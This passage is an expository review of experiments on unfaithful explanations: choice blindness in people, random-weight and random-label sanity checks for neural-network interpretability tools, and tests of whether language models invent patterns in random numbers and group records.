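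Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that many people notice a swap without mentioning it. They asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a screen and explain their choices, and swapped the chosen photograph for the other one in 8 of 30 rounds. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not mentioned, and made few false identifications. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for them anyway.

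People who pick out the swaps after learning about the trick may not have noticed them at the time. They could work out the answer by comparing what they remember choosing with what they remember explaining. But at least three of the ten silent participants must have noticed earlier, because they described the wrong pictures before the researchers revealed anything.

Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after swaps than after unaltered choices, whether or not the participant mentioned the swap. In 2023, Pärnamets and colleagues had already found wider pupils after unreported swaps, but they interpreted this as a possible sign of mental effort without awareness. Pupil size alone can't show whether participants were aware of the swaps, because the body might react to a mismatch without the person being aware of it.

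The evidence that people notice swaps without saying so is weaker for faces, which most of the earlier experiments used. When Grassi and colleagues repeated their study with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women, participants could later identify only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned. They may have missed the others, or noticed them but been unable to remember such similar pictures. Neither experiment used sleight of hand, and the researchers accept that people may have different reasons for keeping quiet when an experimenter hands them a card.

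In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) made it easier for participants to object to a swap. The 80 participants chose faces on a screen and could press a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face" in every round. They still accepted 77% of the swapped faces. Some may have noticed a swap without reporting it, because someone who was happy with the new face had no reason to press the button. Vogel and colleagues also cite several studies in which people's desire to make a good impression was unrelated to whether they detected swaps.

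In another part of that experiment, people made the opposite mistake and rejected choices that were their own. The researchers made the mouse cursor veer towards the face the participant had not wanted, but then displayed the face they had wanted. Participants rejected it 59% of the time, with high confidence. They seem to have inferred their choice partly from where the cursor went, much as an onlooker might.

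| Experiment | What people chose | Swaps they reported, rejected or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces on cards | 13% at the time, at most 26% including later reports |
| Hall and colleagues | Jam or tea | At most a third |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | Pension funds | 28.5% to 37.2% |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Political opinions | About half |
| Vogel and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 23% |
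| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs on a screen | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 60% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, partly because people become suspicious once they have caught one swap. Grassi and colleagues included eight swaps per person, compared with three in the card trick, and found that people reported more of the swaps as the experiment went on. Even so, the rates vary too widely for a single figure to describe how often people miss a swap.

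### Wrong about the choice, or a changed mind

Some philosophers argue that choice blindness and confabulation are different phenomena. The shoppers in the stocking experiment knew which pair they had picked and were wrong only about why, whereas a person in a choice-swap test seems to be wrong about what they picked, though they may instead have changed their mind. Suppose a committee member votes to meet on Tuesday, but the secretary records a vote for Thursday. When the chair asks why they prefer Thursday, the member says that it leaves more time to prepare. The member may have misremembered the vote and made up a reason for it. Or they may have reconsidered Thursday after seeing the note and come to prefer it, in which case they are giving an honest account of their present view and are mistaken only in not realising that it is new.

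The two interpretations imply different later choices. When the question next comes up, the member should vote for Tuesday again if they still prefer it, or for Thursday if they have changed their mind.

Strandberg and colleagues tested whether altering people's answers to political questions had lasting effects. They randomly assigned one group only to read out and confirm the answers on the screen, and another to also explain the reasons behind them. Everyone rated the same issues again later in the session and about a week afterwards. Both groups moved towards the false answers, and the group that gave reasons moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern. People with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

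These shifts suggest that some people changed their minds. An explanation that is false about the original answer can therefore still help an observer predict the next one. But the shifts do not show that participants believed the false answers were theirs. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which people who argued aloud for an estimate in a role-play then moved their own estimates towards it. Participants who noticed that an answer had been altered, but politely defended it anyway, might have persuaded themselves in the same way.

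The evidence from choices between faces is more mixed. In the experiment by Vogel and colleagues, people who had wrongly rejected their preferred face were less likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. But after an ordinary swap, the change in later choices was too small to distinguish from chance. Some participants may have changed their minds while others misidentified their choice, and the same person may do both at different times.

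### Explanations for random events

People also explain events whose causes they cannot know. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. After this operation, an image on the left side of a patient's view reaches only the right hemisphere, while speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues showed one such patient a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow, and his right hand chose a chicken. When they asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

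The explanation fit everything the speaking hemisphere had seen, but the snow had caused the choice. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter", a left-hemisphere system that explains events, sometimes incorrectly. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, connected this idea with the card trick. The comparison is partial, because the participants in the card trick had intact brains and had seen both faces.

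Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga applied the idea to random sequences in 2000. Suppose a light appears at random, at the top of a screen 75% of the time and at the bottom 25%. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 75% of the time. People tend instead to guess each position about as often as the light appears there, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Varying their guesses would be sensible if the sequence had a pattern to discover. In split-brain patients, Wolford and colleagues found that the left hemisphere matched the proportions, while the right came closer to always choosing the more common position. They concluded that the search for patterns depends on the left hemisphere. The study tested very few patients, and it measured their guesses, not how they explained them.

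An experiment by the psychologist Alex Bavelas is a closer match to a null task, because participants put their patterns into words. Later writers usually cite Paul Watzlawick's retelling in *How Real is Real?* (excerpted in TheFinance.sg, 2014) instead of a report by Bavelas. Two people sit on either side of a partition and learn by trial and error to tell slides of healthy cells from slides of sick ones. After each answer, a light marked "Right" or "Wrong" turns on. The first person's lights are accurate, but the second person's depend on the first person's answers, so they give no information about whether the second person was correct.

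As the first person learns, the second sees "Right" more and more often, whatever they answer. Almost any theory therefore seems to work, and the second person can explain each apparent failure by adding another exception to the rule. In Watzlawick's account, the second person ends up with a subtle and complicated theory, which impresses the first person, whose own rules are simple and mostly correct. This illustrates how a plausible explanation can develop without a signal. However, a retelling is weak evidence of how often this happens, and the experiment can't support any estimate without a published sample and results.

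### From some explanations to most

The card trick shows that ordinary people can give specific, confident reasons for a choice they did not make. This holds even if some participants noticed the swap and played along. Researchers still disagree about how many were sincere.

Johansson and colleagues consider the more radical possibility that confabulation is normal and truthful explanation is what needs proving, since explanations of real and swapped choices look so similar. The similarity means a listener can't tell the two apart by how they sound, but it doesn't show that explanations of real choices are usually false. In the pension experiment, most people who missed the replacement still described the fund they had actually chosen. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, people were highly accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence.

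A choice-swap test can't measure how often people explain their ordinary choices correctly, because the participants are explaining a choice they didn't make, and no such explanation can be true. An experimenter who wants to measure this has to keep the real choice and vary its possible causes. The experimenter then also needs Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, to distinguish people who know their own reasons from people who make good guesses about human nature.

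## Random labels and random weights as controls on interpretability tools

Everything a neural network has learned lies in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers can erase what it learned by overwriting the weights with random values, or they can train a new network on randomly assigned labels. Both make useful controls for interpretability tools, which compute an explanation from outside the network instead of asking the network for one. If a tool gives the same explanation for a network that has learned a task and one that hasn't, the tool isn't explaining what the first network learned.

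### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels in standard collections of photographs with random ones, so one frog might be labelled a lorry and the next a ship. The networks still learned the random label of every training picture, with the same training settings. On new pictures from CIFAR10, which has ten classes, they were wrong about 90% of the time, as they would have been by guessing.

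The same networks do well on new pictures when they train on the real labels. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that a network has found a pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports that the networks usually fitted random labels extremely well even when training included techniques meant to discourage memorisation.

However, a network trained on random labels learns something about what pictures look like, though nothing about how they relate to their labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that its weights come to reflect the structure of the pictures, which can help it learn a real task later.

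### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

A heat map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the answer's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. A variant called Guided Backprop discards negative values while working backwards through the network, which produces a cleaner picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these and several other kinds of heat map in two ways.

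The first test used random weights. The researchers took a network that recognised objects in photographs and made heat maps for a picture of a junco, a small bird. They then replaced the network's learned weights with random values, one block of layers at a time, starting nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights remained. After each replacement, they made new maps and compared them with the originals by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

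The gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, a method that marks broader regions using one of the network's later layers. Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. The maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop and GradCAM, also stayed the same. Anyone using either of these last two methods to learn how the network recognised the bird would have seen the same map for a network that couldn't recognise anything.

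With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient×input, the outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the outline is visible even when the gradient is random. But the maps also show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, and this information disappeared almost at once.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. They compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the real labels, using the same test images. For a handwritten zero, the gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. The zero also remained visible in the integrated gradients maps, which the researchers thought an analyst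 could mistake for legitimate explanations. They compared shuffling the labels to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanations stayed the same, they could not have depended on the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

These maps look convincing because they pick out the object in the picture. An edge detector also does this, but it is a simple image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing both tests.

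### Objections to the heat-map tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the choice of images. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. An untrained network may respond more to the digit than to the blank background, and a trained network has to use the digit, so accurate heat maps for the two networks could look alike.

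They therefore made images containing more than one object. In one set, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another set, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted that one for trained networks and both for untrained networks. These images work as positive controls because the researchers knew which object the network had to use. The results show that Guided Backprop can reflect what a network has learned, even though it failed the original tests.

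Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the random-weight test gives a high score to any map that changes, so a tool that produced pure noise would score extremely well. They compared it with a more direct test: they blurred parts of the image and checked whether the network's output changed most when they blurred the parts the map marked as important. Guided Backprop did much better than the gradient on the blurring test.

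They argue that this is partly because randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake unmarked before and after randomisation. This argument is weaker when every layer is random, and Guided Backprop's maps didn't change even then. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies in that case, because an untrained network can respond to outlines.

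Both groups of critics accept that a tool can't explain a network if its output doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as checks to run before using a method, not as a final verdict on existing methods. It is a serious failure if a method's map stays the same when it should change. A method that passes still needs a positive control, because its map may have changed only because it is noisy.

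### Probes and selectivity

Probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal states, can mislead in a different way. A probe that identifies each word's part of speech from a language model's internal states might succeed because the states represent grammar, or because the probe has memorised that "walk" is a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

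Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, and kept the tag the same wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might always count as an adjective and "the" as a number. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined a probe's selectivity:

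selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that has learned a word's tag can predict it the next time the word appears, so the control task is not strictly a null task. Hewitt and Liang deliberately kept each word's tag fixed. If they had drawn a new tag for every occurrence, every probe would have performed at chance on new text, and the test would not have measured memorisation.

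The experiments applied the method to ELMo, a language model from 2018, and to an untrained network that received ELMo's word representations but had not learned to combine words in context.

| Probe | Internal states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
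| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The more flexible probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the simpler one on the real task, but 21.6 points more accurate on the control task. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because it can learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, so its lead in accuracy may only mean that a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

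Other researchers have criticised the control task itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that it removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "walk" can also be a noun, so a simple lookup table would solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on the control task depends only on the probe. This accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so the internal states must matter too. Hewitt and Liang had partly anticipated this, since they attributed the difference between ELMo's layers to how easily a probe could identify words in each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still recommends selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy.

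### Multiple comparisons and the dead salmon

A tool that searches many parts of a network can also find a pattern by luck. Suppose a researcher tests 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level, which means that each test has a 5% chance of a false finding. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature then has to pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance of a false finding back to about 5%. The cost is that real but weak effects become harder to detect.

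*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that made this problem famous. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan without correcting for the number of brain locations they tested. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its internal states and whether each review was positive. Several correlations were significant without a correction, though a correction would remove them. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a probe trained on the same random network could also predict the sentiment with better than chance accuracy.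 The probe could do this because words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment by themselves, and the random layers preserve enough information about the words for the probe to use.

For this reason, the paper recommends comparing a trained network with many random copies as well as with guessing. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on all of them and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

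With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. Every layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, because much of that information is already present in the words and the comparison measures only what training added.

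### Features found in random language models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar check to sparse autoencoders. These tools split a language model's internal states into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can't describe so many features by hand, so a second language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The description scores highly if it helps a model tell whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

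The researchers applied this process to open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of them with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions of features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each word's representation with new random noise every time the word appeared. The scores then fell nearly to chance, so the scoring method did not give every description a high score.

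The descriptions of features in the random models may have been accurate, since those features tended to respond to a single word or part of a word, and a description that names the word is correct. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but not in the random models.

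The scores are sometimes informative. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores distinguished well between trained and random one-layer models, and they found a larger gap themselves in the smallest Pythia models. Other researchers found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

### Comparing an explanation with random words

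Another approach is to leave the model intact and randomise the explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the words that an interpretability tool highlights with random sets of the same number of words. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and the tool highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". When the researchers delete all the other words, the score is 0.72. An empty review scores 0.50, so the two words preserve

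(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 79%

of the effect. The researchers then repeat the calculation with 50 random pairs of words. If the highlighted pair beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would win about half the time.

Deleting words leaves unnatural text, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing the other words with words from other reviews. With replacement, the same explanation preserved only 39% of the effect and had a win rate of 68%. Some real results depended even more on the method. For one Llama model on a reasoning task, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. When the two methods disagree this much, neither figure alone is enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

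The researchers tested seven models on four English tasks with two highlighting tools, giving 56 combinations. When they used deletion, the explanations' win rate against random words was below 50% in 18 of these combinations. Some of the 18 rates were only just below 50%, but others were much lower, often because a gradient-based tool had highlighted a word such as "a" at the start of the sentence.

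Without the random baseline, many of these failures would look like successes. Basu and Chakraborty compared their method with an older measure on 120 combinations of model, task and score, this time testing steps in a chain of thought. The two methods gave different results in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only the older one gave a favourable result. Deleting any part of a text usually changes the model's output.

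Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether the tools highlighted the words that people had marked as reasons for the correct answer. This overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate. The samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship, but the result supports the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

### When several explanations fit

Even an explanation that beats every random baseline may not be the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test whether A alone explains the output, a researcher can switch B off. The output is still correct, so the explanation passes. But B alone passes the same test with A switched off, and an explanation that includes both units also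 fits. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence can't single out one answer. Here, the researcher can solve it with a different experiment, setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0, which rules that explanation out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, leaving the one that includes both.

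In a large network, researchers may not know which experiments would distinguish between the rival explanations, since a backup route may operate only in some contexts. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits. Some researchers believe that each network implements one particular algorithm, which they aim to recover. The paper argues that even if this is true, they would still need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

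### What carries over to explanations in words

Self-explanations need matched baselines too. A researcher who tries many prompts but reports only the most striking confabulation has the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. Basu and Chakraborty have begun to test chains of thought by removing random groups of steps and asking the model to answer again. In preliminary results on school mathematics problems, one leading model was right 93% of the time and another 95%, but they scored 0.86 and 0.01 out of 1, respectively, for how much their answers depended on the written steps. The second model apparently didn't need its written reasoning, though that reasoning may still have described its method correctly.

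Random weights are less useful for testing self-explanations. A heat-map tool is separate from the network, so it still works after researchers randomize the network's weights. But a self-explanation comes from the same weights as the answer, so randomizing them makes a language model write gibberish that nobody would mistake for an explanation. The test makes sense only when a separate, intact model writes the explanation, as in the experiment by Heap and colleagues. Random labels are easier to adapt, since researchers can use them to train a model that judges other models' answers, or put them in the prompt of an ordinary model.

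A language model can answer that it sees no pattern, an option most highlighting tools lack. For example, Basu and Chakraborty selected the top 20% of words in their main experiments, however low the scores, so every text received an explanation. But a verbal explanation can cite any property of the input or any combination of properties, while a heat map can only point to parts of the input. That freedom makes the multiple-comparisons problem harder to correct, because nobody can count how many other reasons the model could have given.

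## Language models asked to find patterns in random data

Researchers have tested whether language models will answer "there is no pattern" when given random numbers, groups with equally good records, or data sets in which the researchers had destroyed every relationship. The results vary widely, partly because the researchers asked the question in such different ways.

### Rules for random numbers

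Ishikawa and colleagues prepared 724 series of whole numbers. Of these, 262 followed a simple rule. They were arithmetic series, which add a fixed amount each time, geometric series, which multiply by a fixed amount, or difference series, which add an amount that itself grows steadily, as in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22. Another 262 were series of the same kinds with a single number off by 1. The other 200 were random, except that in half of them each number had to be larger than the one before.

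The researchers gave five models the first five numbers of each series: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. The prompt was "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence". They then used o3 to grade all 3,620 replies as correctly stating the intended rule, correctly stating another rule, stating an incorrect rule, or calling the series random. In a trial on 21 replies that the researchers had graded by hand, o3 made one mistake about whether a reply was acceptable.

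The rule-following series serve as a positive control. Every model explained all the arithmetic series and at least 95% of the geometric ones. Four of the five also explained at least 93% of the difference series, but GPT-4.1 explained only 36%. Given 9, 14, 23, 36, 53, it answered that the gaps were consecutive primes, although the second gap is 9. Its failures on random series may therefore be partly due to weak arithmetic.

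On the 100 fully random series, the models called the series random in 12.8% of replies. They gave a rule that fitted all five numbers in another 14%, and a rule that didn't in the remaining 73%. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, GPT-4.1 answered that the series alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. This produces 2, 33 and 9, but then 40 instead of 25. Some of the rules from o3 and o4-mini used atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone country codes, and did not fit the numbers either.

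Five numbers can't show that a series has no rule, because a polynomial of degree four or lower fits any five numbers exactly. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, that polynomial gives −68 as the next number. Gemini found a different rule that also fits, based on the squares of odd numbers with 2 added to some of them, and it gives 81. Neither rule helps predict the real next number, which the generator draws at random from 1 to 99. Ishikawa and colleagues nevertheless count a rule like Gemini's as a success, because they check only whether a description fits the visible numbers.

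If anything, this weakness in the design makes the models look better. An exact rule was always available, and most replies still contradicted the numbers in the prompt. The clearest case is o3. As grader, it accepted 52 of its own replies, but in 28 of those it had called the series random, so it accepted only 24 of the 72 rules it had proposed. Knowing how the series were made may have made it a stricter grader, but many of the rules fail on simple arithmetic. For example, o3 proposed reversing the digits and then alternately adding and subtracting 29 to explain the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23. The first step works (45 + 29 = 74), but the second gives 18 instead of 24.

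The invented rules are ungrounded, but the experiment can't show whether they are unfaithful. The models gave only a rule, so there was no separate decision for it to explain. If the researchers had also asked for the sixth number, they could have checked whether each model's prediction followed from its rule.

### What changes when "random" is an allowed answer

In a second run, Ishikawa and colleagues added to the prompt that the model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity.

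| Model | Called random series random: original prompt | "Random" allowed | Explained difference series: original prompt | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% | 36% | 45% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| Average | 12.8% | 75.8% | 85.4% | 88.4% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the average from 12.8% to 75.8%. The models still explained the rule-following series at least as well as before, so they were not simply repeating a word from the prompt. They therefore seem to have invented most of the rules in the first run because they were told to give one, rather than because of a settled tendency to see order everywhere. Gemini was the exception and still proposed a rule for 70% of the random series.

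Letting the models answer "random" also makes a proposed rule better evidence that a series has one. With the original prompt, the models gave a rule for 100% of the arithmetic series and 87.2% of the random ones, a ratio of about 1.15. With "random" allowed, the figures were 100% and 24.2%, a ratio of about 4.1. Checking the rule against the five numbers helps even more. With "random" allowed, o3 accepted a proposed rule in only 2.2% of replies to random series, so the ratio for rules that pass the check is about 45. That figure depends on a handful of replies and on o3's grading.

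Allowing the models to answer "random" helped less when the numbers looked orderly. When random series happened to increase, the models called only 36.4% of them random, up from 4.8% without that option. They also continued to describe series that nearly followed a pattern as if they followed it exactly. In one reply to the original prompt, o3 said that 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 adds eight each time, although the last step is seven.

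These models date from 2024 and 2025. The three models in Ganeshan's 2026 experiment hedged when given sequences without a simple rule, so newer models may need less prompting to do so.

### Two groups with equally good records

Mai and colleagues tested judgements about groups and events rather than numbers. They gave three tasks to nine models, about 100 times each, and to 100 people per task. In the community task, the participant picks a new teammate from one of the two communities mentioned earlier. One community has 18 good and 8 bad deeds, and the other has 9 good and 4 bad. In the investment task, the participant chooses between two companies, one with 16 positive and 8 negative statements and the other with 8 positive and 4 negative.

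In the conspiracy task, the reader rates how connected two events in each of two stories may be, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one story, emails between the reader's boss and a coworker suddenly increase, and the next day the reader is refused a promotion.

| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Average rating of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
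| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral result in the two choice tasks and 4 as the neutral rating in the conspiracy task. By this standard, most models' answers reflected patterns that weren't there, and did so more than people's answers. On average, the models chose the smaller community 31 percentage points less often than people did, and the smaller company 9 points less often. Asking the models to think step by step reduced these differences to 20 and 6 points.

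The researchers ran controls on four of the models. When the two communities had the same number of statements and equally good records, GPT-4o chose the one that was originally smaller 37% of the time, up from 5%, and Llama 8B chose it 52% of the time, up from 17%, so the number of statements must have influenced their choices. When the communities had equal numbers of statements but one had a better record, the models favoured the better one in seven of eight comparisons, so they could use proportions.

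The conspiracy task is not a null task. In its second story, the families of the owners of three rival construction companies stay at the same guesthouse, and later all three companies raise their prices sharply. This gives a reader some reason to suspect collusion, so a rating above 4 isn't clearly a mistake. The controls for this task are more informative than the baseline. When the order of events ruled out the suspected connection, average ratings fell to between 2.5 and 2.7, and when the story included records proving it, they rose to between 6.6 and 7. GPT-5.2 responded to the evidence, but it rated the ambiguous stories almost as high (6.24) as the proven ones (6.98).

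### Whether an even split is the right baseline

The choice tasks have a separate problem, because a reasonable person could always choose the larger group. Both communities behaved well in 69% of the reported cases, but the larger one had 26 cases and the smaller one 13, so the evidence of good behaviour is stronger for the larger one. How much stronger depends on what the chooser believed beforehand.

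Suppose the chooser starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of good behaviour from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The expected rate after seeing the deeds is then

(good deeds + 1) / (all deeds + 2)

This gives 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger community and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller. The difference is tiny, but someone who wants the best teammate should pick the larger community every time rather than half the time. The same holds for the companies, where the figures are 0.654 and 0.643. Even someone who considered the two sides equal would have no reason to split their choices evenly, since any way of breaking a tie is equally good.

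One of the controls partly answers this objection. Mai and colleagues gave the larger side a slightly worse record. The larger community had 16 good deeds out of 24, and the smaller had 9 out of 13. The larger company had 14 positive statements out of 22, and the smaller had 8 out of 12. With a uniform prior, the smaller side is the better choice in both cases. Yet the four models chose the smaller community only 22% to 35% of the time, and three of the four chose the smaller company at most 41% of the time.

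Someone with stronger prior expectations could still justify choosing the larger group. A Beta(5,5) prior treats rates of good deeds near 50% as more likely than extreme ones. It has the same effect as having already seen five good and five bad deeds by each group, so the estimated rate becomes (good deeds + 5) / (all deeds + 10).

| Comparison (larger side first) | Expected rates, uniform prior | Expected rates, Beta(5,5) prior |
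|---|---|---|
| Communities, equal records: 18 of 26, 9 of 13 | 0.679, 0.667 | 0.639, 0.609 |
| Communities, larger one worse: 16 of 24, 9 of 13 | 0.654, 0.667 | 0.618, 0.609 |
| Companies, larger one worse: 14 of 22, 8 of 12 | 0.625, 0.643 | 0.594, 0.591 |

More generally, if the prior counts as much as seeing *a* good and *a* bad deeds, the larger side wins in this control once *a* exceeds about 2.7 for the communities and 4 for the companies. Priors of that strength are not extreme, so although the control rules out the uniform prior as a defence of the models' choices, some sensible priors could still justify them.

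Mai and colleagues found some stronger evidence by reminding three of the smaller models to calculate the proportion of positive statements for each community, choose the higher one and ignore the totals. With this reminder, priors can no longer justify a preference for the larger community, because the instructions define what counts as better. Llama 8B still chose the smaller community only 25% of the time and Gemma 2 only 24%, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 50%. Llama had shown almost no preference when the communities had equally many statements, so its remaining preference probably does reflect an unjustified bias towards the larger one.

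Reversing the records would be a better test for stronger models. If the larger community had 8 good deeds of 26 and the smaller had 4 of 13, any prior centred on 50% would favour the smaller one. A model that simply favoured the community with more good deeds would still pick the larger. Another option is the contingency judgment task from psychology, in which an outcome is equally common with and without a supposed cause. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) adapts this task by describing 20 to 100 cases in words and asking for a rating from 0 to 100. The model can answer 0 to report that the cases give no evidence of an effect, whereas Mai and colleagues' choice tasks require a preference and exclude replies that don't state one.

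The community prompt also told models that there was no right or wrong answer and asked which group they would prefer, so choosing the larger community is not in itself a false claim, though the reasons a model gives may be false. Mai and colleagues sorted the explanations of three models by type. In the community task, 48% of Llama's explanations and 42% of Gemma's relied on a general impression of tone or frequency, such as one group seeming to have more positive and helpful examples. In the investment task, 45% of Llama's explanations listed a company's positive points.

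Such explanations may be faithful even when they are poorly grounded. The number of statements did affect Llama's choice of community, so an explanation that mentions the larger number of good deeds cites a real influence. An explanation that instead cites the group's community spirit omits this influence. Mai and colleagues didn't test individual explanations against the causes of individual choices, so their results are evidence that the reasons were weakly grounded, but not that they were unfaithful.

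### Random labels in the prompt

The coin-flipped email test relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from labelled examples in its prompt. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the labels in such examples with random ones, and the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3, barely fell. The models seemed to answer from what they already knew, and to use the examples mainly to learn what sort of text and labels to expect.

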